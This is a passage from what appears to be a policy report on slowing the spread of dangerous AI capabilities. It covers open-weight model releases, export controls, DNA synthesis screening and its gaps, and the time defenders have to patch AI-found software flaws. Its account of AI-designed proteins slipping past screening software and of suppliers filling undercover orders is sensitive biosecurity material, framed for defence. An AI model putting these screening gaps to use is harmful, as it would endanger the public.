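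A separate complaint is economic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, which sells hosted models, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes this and adds that the misconduct Washington complains of, fraudulent access and smuggled chips, has nothing to do with publishing weights.

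Much of the dispute over safety is about how much a release adds to what people can already download. If an equal model is already public, another release does little extra harm, and withholding it deprives researchers of a useful model for little benefit. If the model would be the first to give small actors a dangerous threshold capability, the developer has more reason to wait, because it can still publish the weights six months later but can't withdraw them once they are public. Waiting also lets it see how people misuse the hosted version. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and advised the government to keep monitoring the risks. Since then, the evidence on models' cyber skills has become stronger and open models have become more capable.

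### Free speech

American law may limit the government's power to control model weights. In 1999, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a federal appeals court panel held that encryption source code was speech and that requiring a licence to publish it was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision.

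Commentators disagree about whether weights are like source code for First Amendment purposes. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they are not, because people use source code to explain ideas to one another, while weights mainly instruct a machine. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that language models are models of expression and deserve the strongest protection. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. They still class limits on open release as a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before publishing, which American courts treat with great suspicion.

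*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building free-speech protections into any licensing system without first settling whether the First Amendment covers weights. Since a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court has expected systems for licensing speech to provide quick decisions, put the burden of proof on the censor and allow prompt court review. Rasser's proposed agency would come close to that standard, but the letter of 12 June did not.

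### China's choice

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government has more influence than Washington over how soon small actors get a frontier capability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not decided whether to restrict open releases. These spread Chinese technology, bring Chinese start-ups investors and attention, and suit companies with too few chips to serve many users themselves. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, because the state already watches online life closely and the largest models need expensive hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to cause one.

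On 16 October 2026 China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). They are part of a draft list of 40 technologies, 14 of which would be prohibited exports and 26 restricted (Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026)). The draft covers running a restricted model on servers abroad but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website or programming interface. In June the United States did the reverse, restricting hosted use but not published weights. The Chinese draft follows the older approach to export control, which treats an export as something that leaves the country.

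So far the practical effect looks small. Within a week, an account linked to Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad (ChinaTechNews, *China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the account also said companies could carry on selling as usual. But requiring registration gives officials an opportunity to refuse. Baker McKenzie describes a possible policy of selective openness, under which China would publish good-enough models and hold back its best. Anyone hoping to download a frontier capability would then have to wait longer, but models already published would remain available.

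## When the laboratory step is the barrier: biosecurity controls

An actor with a capable model may still have to buy DNA, a culture or a machine, or pay a laboratory to do the work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes DNA synthesis as the step where a digital sequence becomes a molecule, regardless of how the sequence was designed. A supplier that checks the order does not need to know whether the customer used Claude, DeepSeek or a textbook. Controls on models weaken when an open-weight model catches up, but order checks still work the same way.

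Governments and companies can apply biosecurity checks to exports, possession of dangerous pathogens, orders for synthetic DNA and laboratory services. The 2025 novice trial tested none of these checks, because its organisers supplied the laboratory and materials.

### The Australia Group

Australia convened the Australia Group in 1985, after Iraq, in its war with Iran, had used chemical weapons made partly from imported materials. Members at first controlled only chemicals, then added biological items in the early 1990s. By then, Iraq had bought bacterial strains from the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit supplier, with the US government's approval. It later admitted using such strains in its weapons programme.

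Forty-two countries and the European Union now take part in the Australia Group. They keep common lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment, and a company that wants to export a listed item needs a licence from its own government. If one member has refused a sale, the others agree to consult it before approving an equivalent sale. Members can also require a licence for an unlisted item if they suspect the buyer wants it for a weapon.

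These rules bind exporters in member countries through each country's own law. The arrangement is not a treaty and has no inspectors. China and Russia are not members, although China has required licences for exports on its own similar list since 2002. Members keep their refusals confidential, so outsiders cannot count the blocked sales. Export licences do not cover purchases within a country, so they work better against a state programme that has to import large equipment than against a small group that can buy what it needs at home.

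### Rules on dangerous pathogens

In 1995 an Ohio man, Larry Wayne Harris, claimed to run a laboratory and ordered plague bacteria by post from the American Type Culture Collection. Prosecutors had to charge him with fraud because owning the bacteria was not a crime. Congress tightened the rules on shipping such agents in 1996 and extended them to possession in 2002, after letters containing anthrax had killed five people.

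Under the resulting Federal Select Agent Program, anyone in the United States who holds a listed agent must register, let the FBI vet staff and accept inspections. About 230 organisations have registered. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), no other federal biosecurity law of general scope carries enforceable penalties, and this one covers only certain agents. Compliance is better documented than for most biosecurity controls, because inspectors visit and the programme publishes yearly figures on losses and accidental releases. But registration cannot stop an approved person who turns dangerous. The FBI concluded that a scientist who worked with anthrax at an Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters.

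In July 2026 the White House approved a separate policy on risky research. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that it replaces oversight based on a short list of pathogens with a judgement about the possible consequences of the work. It restricts experiments that make an agent more dangerous, and some research abroad. This policy also puts the control at the physical step. The Congressional Research Service notes that it applies to laboratory work that follows from a computer design, but not to purely computational research unless a country or organisation of concern takes part.

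Since 2001, Britain has required holders of listed pathogens to notify the government, and the police can check their security and staff. EU members mostly set their own rules on possession, while an EU regulation applies the Australia Group's lists to exports. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, forbids individuals from buying or holding equipment and biological agents on an official control list, and requires organisations to register such purchases.

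### How suppliers screen DNA orders

In 2006 a Guardian journalist bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted him properly. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) counts this among the episodes that exposed the gap in screening. Companies responded by forming the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* recounts that the United States published the world's first national screening guidance in 2010. It asked suppliers to compare orders with the select agent list and the export control list.

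Screening software compares the ordered sequence with those of regulated pathogens and toxins, and the supplier checks who the customer is. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* found that the international standard and the British, American and industry rules share a tiered approach, in which suppliers verify every customer's identity but ask for evidence of a legitimate purpose only when the software flags a sequence. Under the British guidance, customers should declare sensitive orders themselves, and suppliers should ask them to update their details every 18 months (*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

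There is little evidence that suppliers comply. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening, though some others may screen without announcing it. In one test, researchers posing as an organisation with no laboratory placed orders that suppliers should have questioned, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. Those 36 included 12 of the 13 consortium members tested, so a supplier's promise to screen is weak evidence that its checks work.

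### The law in December 2026

The United States has gone furthest in requiring screening, though it has not yet passed a law that covers the whole market. A 2024 framework required federally funded scientists to buy DNA only from suppliers that screened, and relied largely on the suppliers' own statements that they did. An executive order of May 2025 told officials to replace the framework within 90 days, but the replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), the official page, told readers to wait for a new version.

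The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening came out on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main terms:

- Recipients of federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must use software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
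- The screening services must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
- NIST will test suppliers and software with trial orders instead of trusting their statements.
- A violation can cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years, and can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals that take no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts their share of American research on human pathogens at about 25%. A later administration could change the policy, and NIST's work on it depends on funds that Congress has not guaranteed.

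Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would cover the rest of the market. Neither has become law, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Industry support is unusually strong. Some members of the consortium signed a June open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory (GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to want their competitors to do so too.

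RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, a condition on public funding and a binding law. Britain has voluntary guidance, issued in 2024, which covers all users and suppliers in the country but carries no penalty. In August 2026 ministers were considering whether to amend existing law to require screening, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The United States makes screening a condition of public funding.

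The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require every company selling or making synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Suppliers would also have to report suspicious transactions. No EU-wide duty exists yet, and Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

China is the largest market without national guidance on screening. Two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the consortium and attest that they screen. American rules also have some influence there, because foreign suppliers must meet them to sell to federally funded scientists. Buyers in the United States account for 30% to 40% of purchases worldwide, and Mehta and Hopkins think rules for the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

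### Screening and AI-designed proteins

A team led by Microsoft researchers (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) found that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders did not reliably flag AI-designed versions of proteins of concern. The team published the results in *Science* in October 2025, after the software's makers had begun to fix it.

Twist Bioscience, a DNA supplier, says that Microsoft took the problem to the industry consortium and worked with four makers of screening tools, following the software industry's practice of telling those who can fix a security flaw before telling the public. After the fixes, the tools caught on average about 97% of the designs that the researchers judged most likely to work. The team also withheld sensitive details from the paper, and a biosecurity organisation now vets scientists who ask for them.

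The study was done entirely on computers and nobody made the proteins, so "likely to work" is a prediction, and the results do not show how many of the designs would have been dangerous. But they show that a tool can fall behind without its users noticing, which is a reason to test it regularly.

Zakaria and colleagues report that the updated tools still differed in performance in later tests. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that list-based screening will miss more AI-generated agents over time. Mehta and Hopkins instead favour judging a sequence by what it can do. NIST has been developing tests for this, but tools that predict function will also make mistakes, some of which will delay legitimate orders.

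### Benchtop machines and laboratory services

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. The American policy therefore requires new machines to run only jobs authorised by a verified screening service, with limited exceptions for offline use. Many colour photocopiers similarly block the copying of banknotes, although they only have to recognise a few designs.

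The weak point is the machines that laboratories already own. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy covers only new machines and merely encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), writing for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, say that as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

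Controls on laboratory services are further behind. Contract research organisations do experiments for paying customers, and automated laboratories run them with few or no staff. Pathogen rules apply to both if they hold a listed agent, whoever the customer is. The new American policy covers buying DNA and machines but not hiring a laboratory. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of these businesses vet their customers, and Sentinel Bio started a programme on them only in November 2026.

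This gap will matter more as automation replaces hands-on skill. A contract laboratory is also better placed than a DNA supplier to notice a problem, because it sees the aim of the experiment and often discusses it with the customer, while the supplier sees only one sequence.

### Objections about coverage and cost

The commonest objection is that a customer whom one supplier refuses can go to another. Reporting is a partial answer, and some arithmetic shows why. Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 are that more than 80% of suppliers screen and that 90% recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If both hold, and the two are independent, an order sent to a random supplier has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% chance of detection. If suppliers report every order they detect, the chance that somebody reports a customer who approaches three of them is

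1 − 0.28³ = 0.978

or about 98%. If only a tenth of suppliers screen, roughly the share that Zakaria and colleagues could identify, the figure is 27% even if those suppliers never miss anything. The share of orders that suppliers screen is probably higher than a tenth, because the biggest companies do it. But a determined buyer would not choose at random either, which is why Monrad and colleagues want public rules to leave doubt about which suppliers are lax.

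Screening also costs money. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking that a customer is legitimate. That is small for one order, but a supplier that skips the checks can still sell more cheaply and deliver faster. Zakaria and colleagues describe this as a free-rider problem, and it is the main economic argument for rules that bind all suppliers at once.

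*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent on screening. The cost estimate is fairly solid, but the benefit estimate depends on how likely a man-made outbreak is and how much screening lowers that likelihood, and nobody can measure either.

Per-order figures also leave out the burden on universities, few of which have staff trained to review flagged sequences. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who supports the new policy, expects it to create a huge amount of work for biosafety officers. Regulation may also hurt small suppliers more than large ones. Mehta and Hopkins accept that it could entrench the big companies. To reduce that risk, they propose public standards and independent screening firms from which small suppliers could buy screening.

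Gronvall's objection is more basic. Scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering synthetic DNA, so she calls screening only one of many tools. Monrad and colleagues, among the strongest advocates of screening, concede that it may become less robust than they had hoped and say they would then shift their effort elsewhere.

### Harms with no such supplier

Synthetic DNA is a good place for a control because many actors have to obtain it from somebody else, and the order itself contains evidence of what the DNA is for. Most other harms lack at least one of these properties.

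| Harm | Who could check | What the check can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen | DNA supplier | A dangerous sequence, and a customer with no reason to want it |
| Home-made explosive | Chemical seller | An odd buyer or quantity of an ordinary product |
| Email fraud | Bank that receives the money | An account with a strange history, but a normal-looking payment |
| Break-in to a computer network | Server company, if the attacker rents | Computing that looks like any other customer's |
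| Propaganda | Social media platform | Accounts that behave alike, usually after they have posted |

Explosives controls are the closest parallel to biosecurity controls. Since 2021, EU law has barred shops from selling the public high concentrations of certain chemicals that can be used to make explosives, and has required sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Many of these chemicals have everyday uses, so sellers have to judge whether a purchase is suspicious more by the buyer than by the product.

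Fraud passes through banks, and the law has long required them to identify customers and report suspicious transactions. Some researchers want to borrow this method, and Zakaria and colleagues describe a proposal called "Know Your Scientist" that would vet users instead of inspecting their requests. The banks' record is a warning, since the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. A fraudster's payment is one of billions that look the same, but only a small share of DNA orders match a dangerous sequence, so a person can review each match.

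The comparison with biosecurity controls fits cyber attacks worst. A software flaw and the program that exploits it are information, so an attacker can discover them, copy them or get them from a friend. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, which would add a check on rented servers. But an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine and works through hijacked computers places no order that a supplier could refuse.

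## When spread cannot be stopped: using the delay to prepare

Controls on chips and models can only delay the spread of some capabilities. These are threshold capabilities that small actors can use already or will be able to within months, such as writing fraudulent emails, finding flaws in common software and, perhaps later, coaching a novice through known laboratory work. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on British cyber tests, and that delay helps only if defenders use it to prepare.

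### The adaptation buffer

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this delay an adaptation buffer. She argues that a rule aimed at a given level of AI capability has to cover more people every year. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would at first watch enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

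The buffer runs from the first clear forecast of what attackers will soon be able to do with AI until models with that ability are widely available. Governments and companies can lengthen it at either end. Researchers can forecast earlier, for example by running trials of how much a model helps novices, and developers can hold back open releases for a while. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for novices making known pathogens had already begun.

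She would use the time, for example, to train the operators of power and water systems, build new models' abilities into defensive software, and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these as a sketch rather than expert advice. She says the strategy could fail if several threats arrive at once, a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation better at hacking, or infrastructure operators change too slowly.

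The time to prepare may also be shorter than the measured lag between models. Australia's signals intelligence agency considers it "no longer safe" to assume that attackers trail the frontier by many months, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. The agency noted that cheap open-weight models can reproduce many of the discoveries that Anthropic's Claude Mythos made. Reproducing a discovery is probably easier than making it, because the researcher already knows where to look.

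### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to sort possible preparations by dividing the path to harm into five stages: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Most AI policy acts on development and spread, while adaptation acts on the later stages, on the assumption that both will happen.

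The paper's running example is a criminal who uses a model to write deceptive emails tailored to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal designs and sell them to a foreign state.

- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company can keep its employees' names and contact details off the internet, and the state can make punishment likely.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train staff, flag suspicious messages, and let only a few people open sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval.
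- Remedy reduces the damage after a theft. The company can plant false documents among the real ones, and the government can discourage people with the necessary know-how from working for the foreign state, which may be unable to use the designs without them.

The framework does not rank these measures, and Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about how well any of them works. It is most useful for finding categories in which an organization has no measures. For example, a town council that has paid for staff training may find that it has no plan for the week after a successful break-in.

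### The case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that governments should put most of their effort into such preparations. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unforeseen abilities justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026, which led Anthropic to shut off two models, met all three criteria. A voluntary test before release is much less extraordinary by this definition, and they accept that such tests could give defenders useful time.

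They think restrictions can delay access to a dangerous capability by a few months at most. To delay access for longer, a government would have to restrict open weights and then hosted models, and might end up deciding what researchers may publish. A ban also depends on a single chokepoint. If somebody finds a much cheaper way to train models, the ban fails everywhere at once, and the damage is worse where nobody has prepared.

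Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical evidence is the fuzzer, a program that bombards software with odd inputs until it crashes. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and although anyone can download them, they became mainly a defensive tool. But turning a crash into an attack still took a skilled person, and the newest models can both find flaws and exploit them, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect a smooth transition. They recall that 15-year-olds once brought down leading shopping sites, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

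They also explain that governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, money and co-operation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, suggest one source of money, a tax on AI products that rises with their potential to help people make weapons of mass destruction. Developers could offset the tax by building tools for defenders. It would require quantifying each model's risk, which Pan and Cheng admit may not be possible.

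### Harms that nobody can absorb

Delay may give defenders enough time to repair software but not to prepare for disease. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue that the alarm over Mythos was in some ways easy to deal with, because the defenders owned the code and may have needed only a few weeks' notice. Vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure take much longer, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins call perfect resilience to pathogens "nearly impossible". They want safeguards on the models, and they also want governments to screen DNA orders, watch for outbreaks and fill stockpiles before a dangerous model exists.

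Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang go further and, as Toner reads them, want to keep catastrophic capabilities from malicious actors indefinitely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if some technology ever lets a small group destroy a city, society will need strong prevention, because it will not survive for long if it only reacts afterwards.

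Some invented numbers show why the kind of harm matters. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, and better defence cuts that chance to 2.5%. The expected number of successes falls from 5 to 2.5. If the harm is fraud, losses halve. If a single success would be a catastrophe, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one, which falls only from 99.4% to

1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ = 0.92

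or 92%. The calculation leaves out measures that make a success less destructive. If early detection and a fast vaccine can keep an outbreak small, a single success need not be a catastrophe, and most of the disagreement is about whether they can.

Different evidence should change each side's mind. Kapoor and Narayanan think a restriction is harder to justify when a workable alternative exists, so their case would be weaker if well-funded hospitals still failed in exercises against current models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think that if the private response to Mythos works, fast patching will be the reason, so high repair rates should reassure them about software. The equivalent for biology would be DNA suppliers refusing undercover orders and health services noticing a simulated outbreak while it is still small. So far, almost every supplier has filled the undercover orders, which supports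 the pessimists, though most of those suppliers were not covered by a binding rule.

### Early access for defenders

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to use an adaptation buffer. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it would share Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, with organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The project began with about 50 partners, and in June Anthropic invited about 150 more, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In May it also changed its rules to let partners share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public (Quartz, 2026), which allows one firm's discovery to help protect others.

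In October Anthropic widened a separate programme that gives vetted security teams three levels of access. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test on 50 cyber tasks. Anthropic's filters blocked 46 of them for teams with the basic defensive level, none for teams permitted to test systems by attacking them, and all 50 for those with neither.

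By Anthropic's count, the Glasswing partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and its own scans of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total are of high or critical severity. Only some partners answered the survey behind their figure, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as high.

### How many flaws maintainers have fixed

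Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products quietly, so outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the work. Anthropic publishes a dashboard for that part and last updated the figures in November (Anthropic, 2026). Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

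| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Claude had also found 37,966 candidates by November, most of which nobody had yet checked.

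The repair rate depends heavily on who owns the code. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Business customers using another Claude model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were working on their own software. Open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers, had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had sent them, and some had asked it to report more slowly.

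Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, compared two versions of Anthropic's public ledger and found that it gained 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes between September and November. That count understates the fixes, because the ledger marks far fewer flaws as fixed than the dashboard does. The dashboard's total rose by 208 patches over the same period, from 421 to 629, but that is still only one patch for every 57 new findings from Claude.

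Not every finding needs a patch. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the severity ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor. Outside security firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but attackers can't exploit every real bug.

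VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Garrity, who did the count, takes this as a sign of hype, but attackers exploit few flaws in general. According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, more than 40,000 flaws entered the public catalogue in 2025, and the American list of exploited flaws gained about 400. At that rate of about 1%, one would expect about four of the 442 to be exploited, and the difference between four and two could easily be chance.

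### What Britain told organisations to do

A patch only helps once it is installed. According to figures from the telecoms company Verizon, quoted by CyberScoop, organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on the American list of exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full repair rose to 43 days.

On 1 May 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as AI uncovers old flaws (The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*). They should start with internet-facing devices and work inwards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. In June the NCSC's Chichester said "We can’t patch everything", so organisations should also redesign their systems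 and reduce what attackers can reach (Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*).

In April, ministers had already written to business leaders asking boards to oversee cyber security, use the government-backed Cyber Essentials certificate and follow the NCSC's free warnings (Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*). Ministers said the same steps protect against ordinary attacks. The certificate requires firms to install important updates within 14 days, a third of the median time in Verizon's figures. The advice is sound, but most organisations that needed the letter had ignored the same advice for years.

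The United States has ordered, not just advised, its federal agencies to patch the most urgent flaws within three days. Officials told CyberScoop that at one large agency only 1% of flaws fell under that deadline, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Sorting flaws this way probably takes fewer resources than any other way of making better use of a short delay.

### Detection and vaccines

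The lag for cyber skills is four to seven months, but nobody has measured the equivalent for biological skills. The time available to prepare is probably longer for biology, because a novice who downloads a capable model still needs practice and materials, and most biological preparation would need that extra time.

Britain authorised a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, 327 days after scientists shared the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut that time to 100 days. Nobody can make a vaccine against an unknown pathogen in advance, so preparation means having factories, trial sites and general-purpose vaccine technology ready.

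Detection can start sooner. In September 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began testing volunteers among passengers arriving at a few airports. Within about four months it had detected two new coronavirus variants before anyone else in the country reported them, one by a week and the other by about six weeks. A national system would take much longer to build, but a small, useful one could be built within the delay. Detection and vaccines also help against natural outbreaks, so the money is not wasted if the forecast about AI is wrong.

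| Preparation | Time it has taken | Does a delay of four to seven months suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| A company repairs its own code | Over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, across many customers | Yes |
| Volunteers repair open-source code | One reported flaw in eight patched nearly seven months after Glasswing began | No, with current staffing |
| Organisations install a patch | Median of 43 days, but only 26% of exploited flaws fully repaired | Yes for well-run organisations |
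| Airport testing for new variants | Useful results within about four months | Yes, on a small scale |
| A vaccine for a new disease | 327 days | No |
| American rules on DNA screening | 29 months from the executive order to full effect | No |

Even the favourable entries leave little time to spare. Software companies usually give maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. If a maintainer uses all 90 and customers take the median 43 to install the patch, the total is 133 days, more than four months but less than seven.

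### Signs of an unspent delay

The usual mistake is to announce a delay and act as if the announcement were enough. In the United States, for example, the new policy on DNA screening came out 15 months after its deadline. If Toner was right that the biological buffer had already begun, much of it passed during those 15 months.

An outsider can look for several signs that a delay is being used to prepare. The announcement should name the people who have to act, the work they have to finish and the date when the delay will probably end. Its sponsors should count patches installed, since the number of flaws found measures the model's work rather than protection. A project that receives ten times as many reports with the same volunteers has not prepared. The PHP Foundation was in roughly that position this autumn.

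The most telling figure is how long defenders would take to clear their backlog at the current pace:

clearing time = unrepaired flaws ÷ repairs per day

Open-source maintainers patched 532 of the flaws Anthropic reported in the 164 days between 22 May and 2 November, or about 3.2 a day. At that rate, fixing the 4,458 still open would take about 1,370 days, nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Some of those reports are mistaken or trivial, and maintainers may have fixed others without announcing it. If only half need work, clearing them would still take almost two years. If clearing the backlog takes longer than the expected delay, defenders are not patching fast enough.

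Prioritising can change that result. If attackers exploit only 1% of the open flaws, as in the past, maintainers could fix those 45 in two weeks, provided somebody could identify them. But that rate may be too low now, because it dates from a time when writing an attack took a skilled person days or weeks.

Outsiders need data to make such checks. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of findings it has reported or plans to report, so anyone can later compare the published details with the original entry. These fingerprints cover only the open-source findings, while the 129,000 flaws in partners' products have no equivalent public record. In biology, governments could publish these figures when the delay begins and every few months afterward: the share of undercover DNA orders that suppliers refuse, the number of days between a test sample and an alarm, and the stock of masks and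 vaccines.
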